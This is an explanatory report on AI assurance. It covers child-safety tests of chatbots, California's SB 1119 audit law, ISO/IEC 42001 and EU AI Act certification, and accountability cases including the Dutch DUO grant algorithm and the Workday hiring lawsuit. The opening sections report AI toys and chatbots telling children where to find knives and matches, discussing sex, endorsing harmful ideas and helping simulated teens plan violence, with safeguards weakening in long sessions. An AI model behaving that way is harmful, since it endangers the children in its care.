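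AI toys put chatbots in products made for children as young as three. The American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, but one would not stay online. Adult testers asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult subjects, in both short and long sessions. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that used an OpenAI model, told them where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened in longer sessions.

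OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy withdrew the bear but resumed sales later the same month after its own safety review. A test of three toys can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is across the market. In January 2026 Common Sense Media reported that 27% of the replies in its own tests of AI toys were unsuitable for children.

Researchers have tested chatbots on a larger scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds for *Fake Friend* (2025). The psychiatrist Andrew Clark did something similar with therapy and companion chatbots in *The Ability of AI Therapy Chatbots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). Brewster and colleagues simulated teenagers' health emergencies in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025). The American campaign groups ParentsTogether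 Action and Heat Initiative used children's accounts on Character.AI.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 60 prompts to ChatGPT's underlying model, repeated to get 1,200 replies | 53% of replies harmful |
| Clark | 10 chatbots, 60 harmful ideas proposed by fictional teenagers | Chatbots endorsed 32% of the ideas |
| Brewster and colleagues | 25 chatbots, 75 conversations | Inappropriate responses from companion chatbots in 78% of conversations, and from general assistants in 17% |
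| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative | 50 hours of conversation | 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes |

None of these figures measures the chance that an ordinary child will come to harm. CCDH chose prompts that were likely to produce dangerous answers, so its 53% applies only to prompts of that kind. It also sent the repeated prompts through OpenAI's developer interface, which may lack some of the app's protections. The two groups that tested Character.AI counted harmful interactions per hour, and testers who steer conversations towards harmful topics will record more of them. Campaign groups also have a reason to publicise bad results.

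The two academic tests are more cautious but small. Clark's 19 endorsements out of 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 44%, even if the answers are independent. The finding by Brewster and colleagues is useful because it compares two kinds of product on the same emergencies, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. All of these tests used models from 2025, many of which companies have since replaced, but newer models are not necessarily safe. In March 2026, CCDH and CNN reported that eight out of ten popular chatbots usually helped testers who posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence.

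### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and take measures against sexually explicit content. The law does not require an audit. That year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept minors away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He promised to work on another bill. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then jointly proposed a ballot measure but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected.

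The new bill, SB 1119, built on that proposal and was named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), shows that Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026. LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) reports that he signed 13 laws to protect children from technology that day.

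| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Companies must assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Rules on crisis response, harmful replies and default time limits also begin |
| 1 January 2028 | The Attorney General must have a public system for reporting incidents |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of chatbots already on the market |
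| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue ends |

SB 1119 seems to leave a gap before the first of these dates. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, six months before the replacement duties start.

After the first audit, a company needs another every two years. It also needs one before a substantial change to the chatbot if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The auditor must report whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, describe its protections for children and include records of how it tested them. An auditor could meet these requirements by reading the company's test results, without simulating any conversations. Such an audit would resemble TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety process, which did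 not establish how well the cars drove.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on a second bill, AB 1405. The longer version would require auditors to have proven competence, ban fees that depend on the result and make the lead auditor certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The shorter version omits these provisions and applies if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, so the shorter version should apply.

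AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars them from audits in which a financial or other interest could impair their independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The bill's official summary mentions no examination or minimum experience for auditors. The state has until 1 January 2029 to open the register, and auditors don't have to be on it until that day. A company could therefore finish its first child-safety audit in 2028, before its auditor had to register.

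The public will see only a short summary of the results, which the company posts on its website. The Attorney General receives a longer summary and can ask for the full report only "for cause". The full report remains confidential. Earlier drafts would have required an annual public report on the audits. They would also have sent every full report to the Attorney General, as the successive summaries in CalMatters (2026) show. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over harm from some violations, such as failures in crisis response, but not over a missing or poor audit.

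### The objections and the replies

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill overly prescriptive and burdensome, and American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups. The revenue threshold largely addresses the concern about start-ups, but it also exempts many small companies from audits until 2032. These probably include makers of companion apps, the kind of chatbot that did worst in the comparison by Brewster and colleagues. Some AI toys may not be covered at all, because the legal definition of a companion chatbot excludes certain standalone voice-activated devices.

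A more basic objection is that no agreed test exists. Two auditors could examine the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could hire the more lenient one. SB 1119 requires companies to cite the public benchmarks they consulted, describe any other tests, and explain why if they relied on public benchmarks alone. Supporters can fairly reply that safety tests for cars also developed through use. But a common standard can emerge only if outsiders can compare the tests, and California will keep the full reports confidential. The state could publish the number, length and failure rate of each company's test conversations without revealing trade secrets.

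Age checks reduce privacy, because a company can identify children only by learning something about everyone's age. SB 1119 tries to limit this by using an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, so a chatbot company doesn't have to collect identity documents. The bracket is only as reliable as the information someone entered when setting up the device, and a child who borrows a parent's phone may be treated as an adult. An auditor should measure how often this happens before recommending more intrusive checks. A company can also avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections for children.

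The law may also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law that made companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material online. SB 1119's risk assessments look similar enough to be vulnerable to the same challenge. Its supporters can argue that it regulates how a product behaves towards a child, not which opinions adults may read. In 2025 a federal judge in the Setzer case declined, at an early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. A court could also strike down the limits on what chatbots tell children but leave the audits in place, because the law allows the rest of its provisions to stand if some are struck down.

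Critics also object that audits will come too late. Existing chatbots can run without one until 2029, although chatbots launched after that need an audit first. The company's own risk assessment determines whether a later update needs an extra audit, so a company that overlooks a danger also avoids the outside check that might have found it. Supporters can reply that, from July 2027, companies must assess risks before release. These assessments would protect children better if the auditor kept a set of long test conversations secret from the company and ran them on every substantial update, whether or not the company expected a problem.

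## What does a certificate prove about an AI system?

A certificate proves that an independent body found that a specific thing met a specific standard at the time of the assessment. For AI, that thing is usually the way a company organises its work, not the product it sells. A company can get the best-known AI certificate, to the standard ISO/IEC 42001, without any outsider testing its software, and California's chatbot audits don't require such testing either. The European Union's AI Act does set requirements for the product itself if the system is high-risk, but for most of the uses it lists, the developer decides whether its own product meets them.

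### Four kinds of certificate

| What the certifier examines | Example | What the certificate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | A company's rules for developing and using AI | The company has suitable rules and follows them | Whether any of its products is fair, accurate or safe |
| Product | One version of a hiring tool, tested against set limits | That version met the limits on the data used | Later versions and other uses |
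| Audit process | An audit firm's method for testing bias | The firm applies the method consistently | Whether the method suits a given system |
| Person | An auditor's knowledge and experience | The auditor had the required skills | How well the auditor did a particular job |

Certificates for audit processes are still rare. The UK government warned in 2025 that they could suggest agreement on good practice where there is none. It also cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Certifying that a bad metric was applied consistently would only make the metric look more credible. Accountants can already use their general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, for AI. But *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, reports that people in the profession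 still debate whether the standard is enough.

Certificates for people have advanced further. In August 2026 the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited the certification company PECB to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026).

BSI, the British standards body, also sells a product test that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets, but a company can get BSI's management certificate without buying it.

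### How a certified company can sell a biased product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Managers have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and decide how to treat them. They also have to assess how their systems could affect people, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality and testing. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

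The certification audit has two stages. Auditors first read the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation must correct any serious failing before it gets the certificate, but only needs a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

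Ardley, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. Its policy is to compare men's and women's selection rates before each release and hold back any version with an impact ratio below 0.7. In the latest test, the software selected 300 of 1,000 men and 216 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.72, so the product manager signed the report and released it. The auditor samples this release, finds the test report and the signature, and sees that the manager applied the limit correctly, so Ardley gets its certificate.

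The same software would fail the American four-fifths test, and the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance (*z* is about 4.3). A good auditor might ask why Ardley chose 0.7, because ISO/IEC 42001 expects a company to consider its legal duties and its effects on people. But the standard sets no limit, and the auditor doesn't run the software. If the software also marks down applicants who have been off work through illness, the auditor probably won't find out unless Ardley has looked for the problem.

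A certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope. Ardley could certify the team that makes its ranking software and leave out the team that makes its video-interview tool.

The rules for certifiers forbid companies to put a management-system mark on a product, because buyers might think someone had tested the product. People still confuse certification of a management system with testing of a product. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) told manufacturers that certification offers independent assurance that "their AI systems" meet recognised governance benchmarks. A purchasing manager could easily think this meant the software itself had been assessed.

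### Accreditation of the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers need a way to tell which certifiers are competent. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS assess certifiers against two standards. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the competence, impartiality and consistency of all management-system certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. An auditor who knows only factory quality control may not realise, for instance, that a test is invalid if the developer trained the model on the test data.

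UKAS developed its scheme through a pilot in which its assessors watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to finishing and another 12 were going through the process. BSI (2025) announced that November that it was the first to gain accreditation. ISOQAR had gained it by March 2026, and LRQA has also been accredited. UKAS has since closed the pilot and now handles applications as part of its normal work.

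BSI's accreditation for this standard was the first from UKAS. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) calls it the world's first, but BSI's own announcement also mentions an accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body. BSI later added an American one (BSI, 2026).

Accreditation makes it less likely that a certificate was carelessly issued or simply bought. But UKAS examines the certifier, the certifier examines Ardley, and only Ardley examines the software.

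### What the EU will require of high-risk systems

The AI Act requires the developer (the "provider") of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into use.

If Ardley sells its software in the EU, it will need a risk management process, suitable training data that it has checked for bias, automatic logs, instructions for employers and a way for people to oversee the system. It will also have to show that the software is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and test it before sale using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Its technical file must describe the design, the origin and labelling of the data, possible discriminatory effects and the plan for monitoring the software after sale. The file must also include signed and dated test reports. Finally, Ardley will need a quality management system that assigns responsibility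 for matters such as data, design changes and serious incidents.

These duties apply to the product much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A regulator could use the technical file to challenge the 0.72 ratio. But the Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups either, so Ardley would still choose its own threshold and defend it later.

Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system. A notified body is a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

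| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration, courts or critical infrastructure | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric AI, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, or the developer if it has followed harmonised standards for all the requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

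A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably fall into the first group, so the city would assess its own work. A self-assessing developer checks its quality system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the AI system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU law.

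A notified body examines the same quality system and file, but it can also demand more evidence or run its own tests. It can see the training data and, if other methods have failed, the model itself. Its identification number then appears beside the CE mark. Ardley's mark would have no number because only Ardley would have judged the software. National authorities can still investigate the software later and order it off the market.

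Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The amended AI Act keeps this option only for manufacturers that also follow harmonised standards or official "common specifications" for all the AI requirements. Notified bodies already approved under a product law may assess AI in products covered by that law for now, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendments also moved machinery out of this system, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

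Systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If Ardley sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without an assessment. The exemption could discourage Ardley from correcting a bias if the correction would count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

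### One harmonised standard so far

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy without specifying how to measure it. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. The Commission requests them, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a developer who follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity can save the developer from having to invent and defend its own method.

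The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Their delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

Only one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, is in force. It has given the presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is forecast for publication in January 2027, and its *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, in May 2027. That would leave developers about six months to apply the logging standard before the first rules take effect.

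If Ardley follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that its quality system is adequate, but not that its data are representative or its software accurate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of this first standard when it announces that the standard "changes everything". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption under the Act. A developer of face recognition could not yet choose to assess itself, because the standards it would have to follow don't exist.

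To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on the draft went well. When they skip the vote, they hold comments from the consultation until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Developers get the standard sooner, but it may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

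### The PIP breast implants

A factory with a certified quality system can still make a dangerous product, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold its implants with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and the implants' design, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. But PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

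French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. A British review later found that they ruptured at least twice as often as other brands. In 2013 a French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP could therefore hide the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived and show them paperwork for the approved gel.

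Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim.

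The Paris Court of Appeal took a stricter view of the same certifier, ruling in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Part of the argument in the French case concerned purchasing records, because PIP had bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making. An auditor could have discovered this by comparing gel purchases with implant production, without cutting open any implants.

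A dishonest software company could make the same kind of switch more easily, because two models can look identical on screen. Unannounced tests of the version that customers use would help catch it.

After the scandal, the EU changed its law on medical devices to require surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and allows them to run extra tests during those audits, but it does not require surprise visits or repeated testing. Notified bodies do not audit systems that developers assess themselves.

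### The case for certificates

Unlike PIP, most companies don't lie to their certifiers. Certification can force an honest company to make decisions it had neglected, such as who may stop a release and what happens after a complaint. The records also help outsiders. For example, if a rejected applicant sues Ardley, the signed report will show who knew about the 0.72 ratio and released the software anyway.

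Common requirements make purchasing easier too. A council comparing five suppliers can accept a certificate as evidence that each has a procedure for incidents, and spend its time on their systems' error rates for different groups. Small councils benefit most, because they rarely employ anyone who could examine a supplier's management in detail.

Certificates and conformity rules also put pressure on companies further up the supply chain. Ardley may build its product on another company's language model and know little about how that company trained it. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The 2026 amendments added fines for companies that break this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

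### Who decides how much bias is acceptable?

The most serious objection to these standards is that they leave the hardest decisions open. Ardley chose a limit of 0.7, and another certified company might choose 0.9. If CEN and CENELEC set one limit in a standard, buyers could compare products more easily, but a private committee would then decide how much inequality the law tolerates.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and officials replied that they had no documents showing them. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission added that it monitors the work closely and reviews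 each standard before endorsing it. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, where they can explain the law and warn about weak drafts but do not write the technical content.

The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review is meaningful. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) still urges the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. It seems reasonable to let technical committees decide how to measure and report a gap between groups. Lawmakers or a regulator should decide in public how large a gap a company may leave uncorrected, because that is a political question.

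### Changing products and small companies

If Ardley updates its software every month, its auditor will see at most a sample of the dozen versions released between annual visits. A management certificate suits frequent updates better than a product certificate does, because it covers the procedure for making changes. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial change, except when a system keeps learning after sale and the developer described the changes in the original assessment. Like the American change plans for medical AI, this exception gives little protection against unplanned changes.

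Certification also takes time and money. According to the UK government, security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer products, took six months to a year on average and cost so much that many companies opted out. A fixed cost of £30,000 would be 0.03% of sales for a company with sales of £100 million, but 6% for a company with sales of £500,000. A certificate requirement could therefore favour large suppliers even if their products were no better.

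The 2026 amendments are meant to reduce this burden in Europe. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system. They and somewhat larger firms may also use a shorter form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The amended Act still holds every developer to the same level of protection, which is right because a company with ten employees can sell software that ranks a million people.

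### Do certified companies make better AI?

No published study seems to have compared AI from ISO/IEC 42001-certified companies with AI from similar uncertified companies on error rates, bias or injuries. Accredited certification is so new that there has been little time for such a study. A simple comparison would also mislead, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. A better study would follow companies before and after certification, alongside similar ones that had not applied, and have outsiders test both groups' products.

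The closest evidence comes from ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management in any industry. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their sales and wages grew faster. Injury rates among their workers fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This suggests that certification may be good for business, but it is weak evidence that certification makes products safer, because the study measured injuries to workers, not harm to customers.

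## Who answers for the harm when an AI system has been assured?

Audited and certified systems can still hurt people, and then someone has to explain what happened and put it right. Assurance can provide much of the evidence, but a court, a regulator or a parliament has to act on it. In the Netherlands, outside audits of a student finance agency helped about 10,000 people get back money the agency had wrongly taken. In California, a court has let a software company withhold its bias tests from the job applicants who are suing it.

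### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same elements in England's Magna Carta of 1215. Twenty-five barons formed the forum, any four of them could bring the king a complaint and demand redress, and the barons could use force if he refused. Kun adds a last step, correcting the system, because the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct.

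Suppose a benefits agency buys software that reads applications for a disability benefit of £100 a week and recommends whether to approve them. An outside auditor tests it on a sample of old applications containing only typed letters, and reports that it wrongly recommends refusal for 4% of eligible people, below the agency's limit of 5%. Owen, who has severe arthritis, then applies with a handwritten letter from his doctor. The software can't read handwriting, so it treats his medical evidence as missing and recommends refusal. A caseworker agrees, and Owen waits 30 weeks for a successful appeal.

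| Part of accountability | What the audit report offers Owen | What he still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How the auditor tested the software and how often it failed | The reason for his own refusal |
| Questions | Gaps to ask about, such as handwritten letters | Someone with a duty to reply |
| Judgement | An opinion on whether the software met the 5% limit | A ruling on whether the refusal was lawful |
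| Consequences | Support for a complaint | Payment, and perhaps a penalty for the agency |
| Correction | Recommendations | Someone with the power to enforce them |

Kun compares these parts with the stages of a typical AI audit and counts publicity and advocacy as the sanction. Publicity may be enough to punish a shop, whose customers can go elsewhere, but it may not be enough to punish a benefits agency, because people like Owen can't apply to a different one.

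### Three reasons why nobody seems responsible

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to find one who is to blame for its failure. In Owen's case, the developer left out handwriting because the contract didn't mention it. The agency's buyers had never heard about handwritten letters, the auditor used the sample it received, and the caseworker trusted software that had passed an audit.

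Each of them has an excuse, but that doesn't make them all blameless. The agency could have learned about handwritten letters by asking its own post room. Good assurance records, such as contracts, test plans and signed approvals, help by showing who decided what. Nissenbaum also recommended clearer standards of care and strict liability, under which even a careful producer pays for the harm a defect causes.

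Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn create a deeper problem, because people are morally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Suppose the software had instead learned from past decisions to mark down people who had held many short jobs, as Owen had because of his illness. No programmer would have written that rule, so on Matthias's view there might be nobody to blame for the result.

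The argument is strongest for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed. The agency could have found this error by comparing results for people with and without interrupted careers, and it chose to judge disabled people with software whose behavior it couldn't fully predict. Audits narrow Matthias's gap, because once an auditor has reported an error, nobody who has read the report can call it unforeseeable.

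Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

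If Owen's caseworker handles 40 applications in an eight-hour day, each gets 12 minutes. The agency can truthfully say that a person made the final decision, but 12 minutes may be too short to notice an unread letter. An audit of human oversight should therefore measure how long staff spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

Lawyers can reply to all three theorists that the law doesn't need to find a culprit, because it can decide in advance who must pay. The agency refused the benefit, so it owes Owen £3,000, however many people contributed to the mistake. Connecticut has done something similar for hiring. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that employers there have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

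This is a good way to decide who pays, but an organisation can treat compensation as a running cost. The agency also still doesn't know what went wrong or which other applicants sent handwritten letters, so somebody has to investigate.

### How audits reopened the Dutch student-grant cases

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home, and some falsely claim to have moved out. From 2012 the student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used an algorithm to decide whom to check. The algorithm gave more risk points to students who were younger, attended vocational colleges or lived near their parents. Staff went through the resulting list and chose addresses for contractors to visit. DUO then reclaimed grants and imposed fines.

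In 2023 Dutch journalists revealed that the checks mainly affected students with a migration background, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. The education minister immediately halted the selection method and hired the accounting firm PwC to examine it. DUO commissioned further research from the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

The minister reported the findings to parliament in a letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024). The algorithm had labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's staff made the bias worse by selecting students with a non-European background for home visits six times as often. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education predicted misuse poorly, so DUO could have discovered years earlier that it had no good reason to use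 them.

Nissenbaum's theory fits this case better than Elish's, because the researchers found no sign that any official discriminated on purpose, and instructions that looked neutral, such as not visiting student residences, may have contributed to the bias. Elish's theory doesn't fit well because the staff added to the bias themselves.

Students had taken DUO to court before the audits, but DUO lost only a quarter of those cases. A student acting alone could dispute what the inspectors had seen, but would have struggled to show how DUO chose its targets until the audits provided that evidence. In October 2024 the district court of Overijssel overturned a decision against one student because DUO had obtained its evidence through discriminatory selection. The minister expected about 80 pending cases to end the same way, and concluded that the audit findings were new facts that entitled other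 students to reopen closed cases.

The government therefore decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that the method had led to between 2012 and June 2023, without waiting for students to ask. In April 2026 it also accepted liability for the harm, as Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) explains. It is to offer €2,000 plus interest to students who had to pay DUO, though they can try to prove larger losses instead, and €500 to those who only had a home visit. The scheme should cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and may run until 2030.

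The students got an explanation, an apology, a court ruling and a promise of compensation. The minister also had to answer for the checks in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But journalists prompted all this, eleven years after the checks began, and DUO itself will handle the compensation claims. The scheme will also pay students who did cheat, because the government can't lawfully use the evidence against them.

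### Rite Aid and testing as a penalty

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Rite Aid failed to take reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. One person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. A supplier's contract disclaimed any promise that the product was accurate.

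In December 2023 the FTC announced an order banning Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. To use a similar biometric system, the company would have to assess the risks and test the system before use and at least once a year afterwards. It would have to shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the photographs it had collected for face recognition and any algorithms it had developed from them.

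The FTC's order made Rite Aid responsible for testing the software it used, so the company could not blame whoever had built it. Other retailers could also see from the order what the FTC expects. But the customers whom staff had wrongly accused got nothing from it. Rite Aid went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last shops that October, so nobody will learn from its testing programme whether the order would have worked.

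### Does a software supplier answer for hiring bias?

Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's recruitment software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. American employment law applies mainly to employers, so the court first had to decide whether a software supplier could be liable.

A California district court asked both sides in a case to consider a supplier that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college. The court asked "whether any entity would be liable", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The employers might not know what the tool did, and the supplier would not be the employer, so both could escape liability. Judge Rita Lin closed this gap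 in July 2024 by ruling that a supplier can be liable as the employers' agent if the employers have handed it part of the hiring process.

Later rulings widened the case. In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she confirmed that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from seemingly neutral practices that disadvantage older people, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she allowed claims under California law and a claim that Workday's software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

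No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the age claim and to refuse the applicants permission to sue on behalf of potentially millions of others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions they challenge", because each employer switches on the features, configures them and decides whom to reject. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

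Workday points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison proves little, because most job applications end that way. To learn whether the features made a difference, someone would have to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without them. Workday says the data in the case don't include applicants' ages.

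The applicants have had trouble getting better data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts give its customers ownership of the applicants' records, so the court would not order Workday to produce them. Some of those customers replied that the applicants should get the data from Workday. The problem of many hands here makes it harder to obtain evidence as well as to assign blame.

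### Evidence of care, evidence of knowledge

Workday says it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The applicants asked to see the tests of one feature, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps such advice confidential, therefore covered the data, the code and the results. A public fact sheet mentioning the tests did not cancel the protection. Judge Lin upheld the order in June.

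This protection has a limit. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for lawyers who defend employers, Workday would put the privilege at risk if it argued in court that its tests show the tools are fair. The newsletter advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators, which are much harder to keep secret. Even a mediocre compulsory audit can therefore leave evidence that an injured person can use.

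The case for privilege is that companies might not look for bias at all if anything they found could be used against them. This is a serious worry, but privilege leaves the public with only a company's word that it ran tests and no way to check the results. A fair compromise would be to require any company that advertises its tests to publish the results.

When a court does see an audit, both sides can use it. Suppose Owen sues the agency for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The agency can cite the 4% error rate as evidence that it was careful. But if the report also recommended a test with handwritten letters, Owen can use that recommendation to show that the agency knew about the danger and did nothing. Robodebt's officials were in a similar position after receiving legal advice against the scheme.

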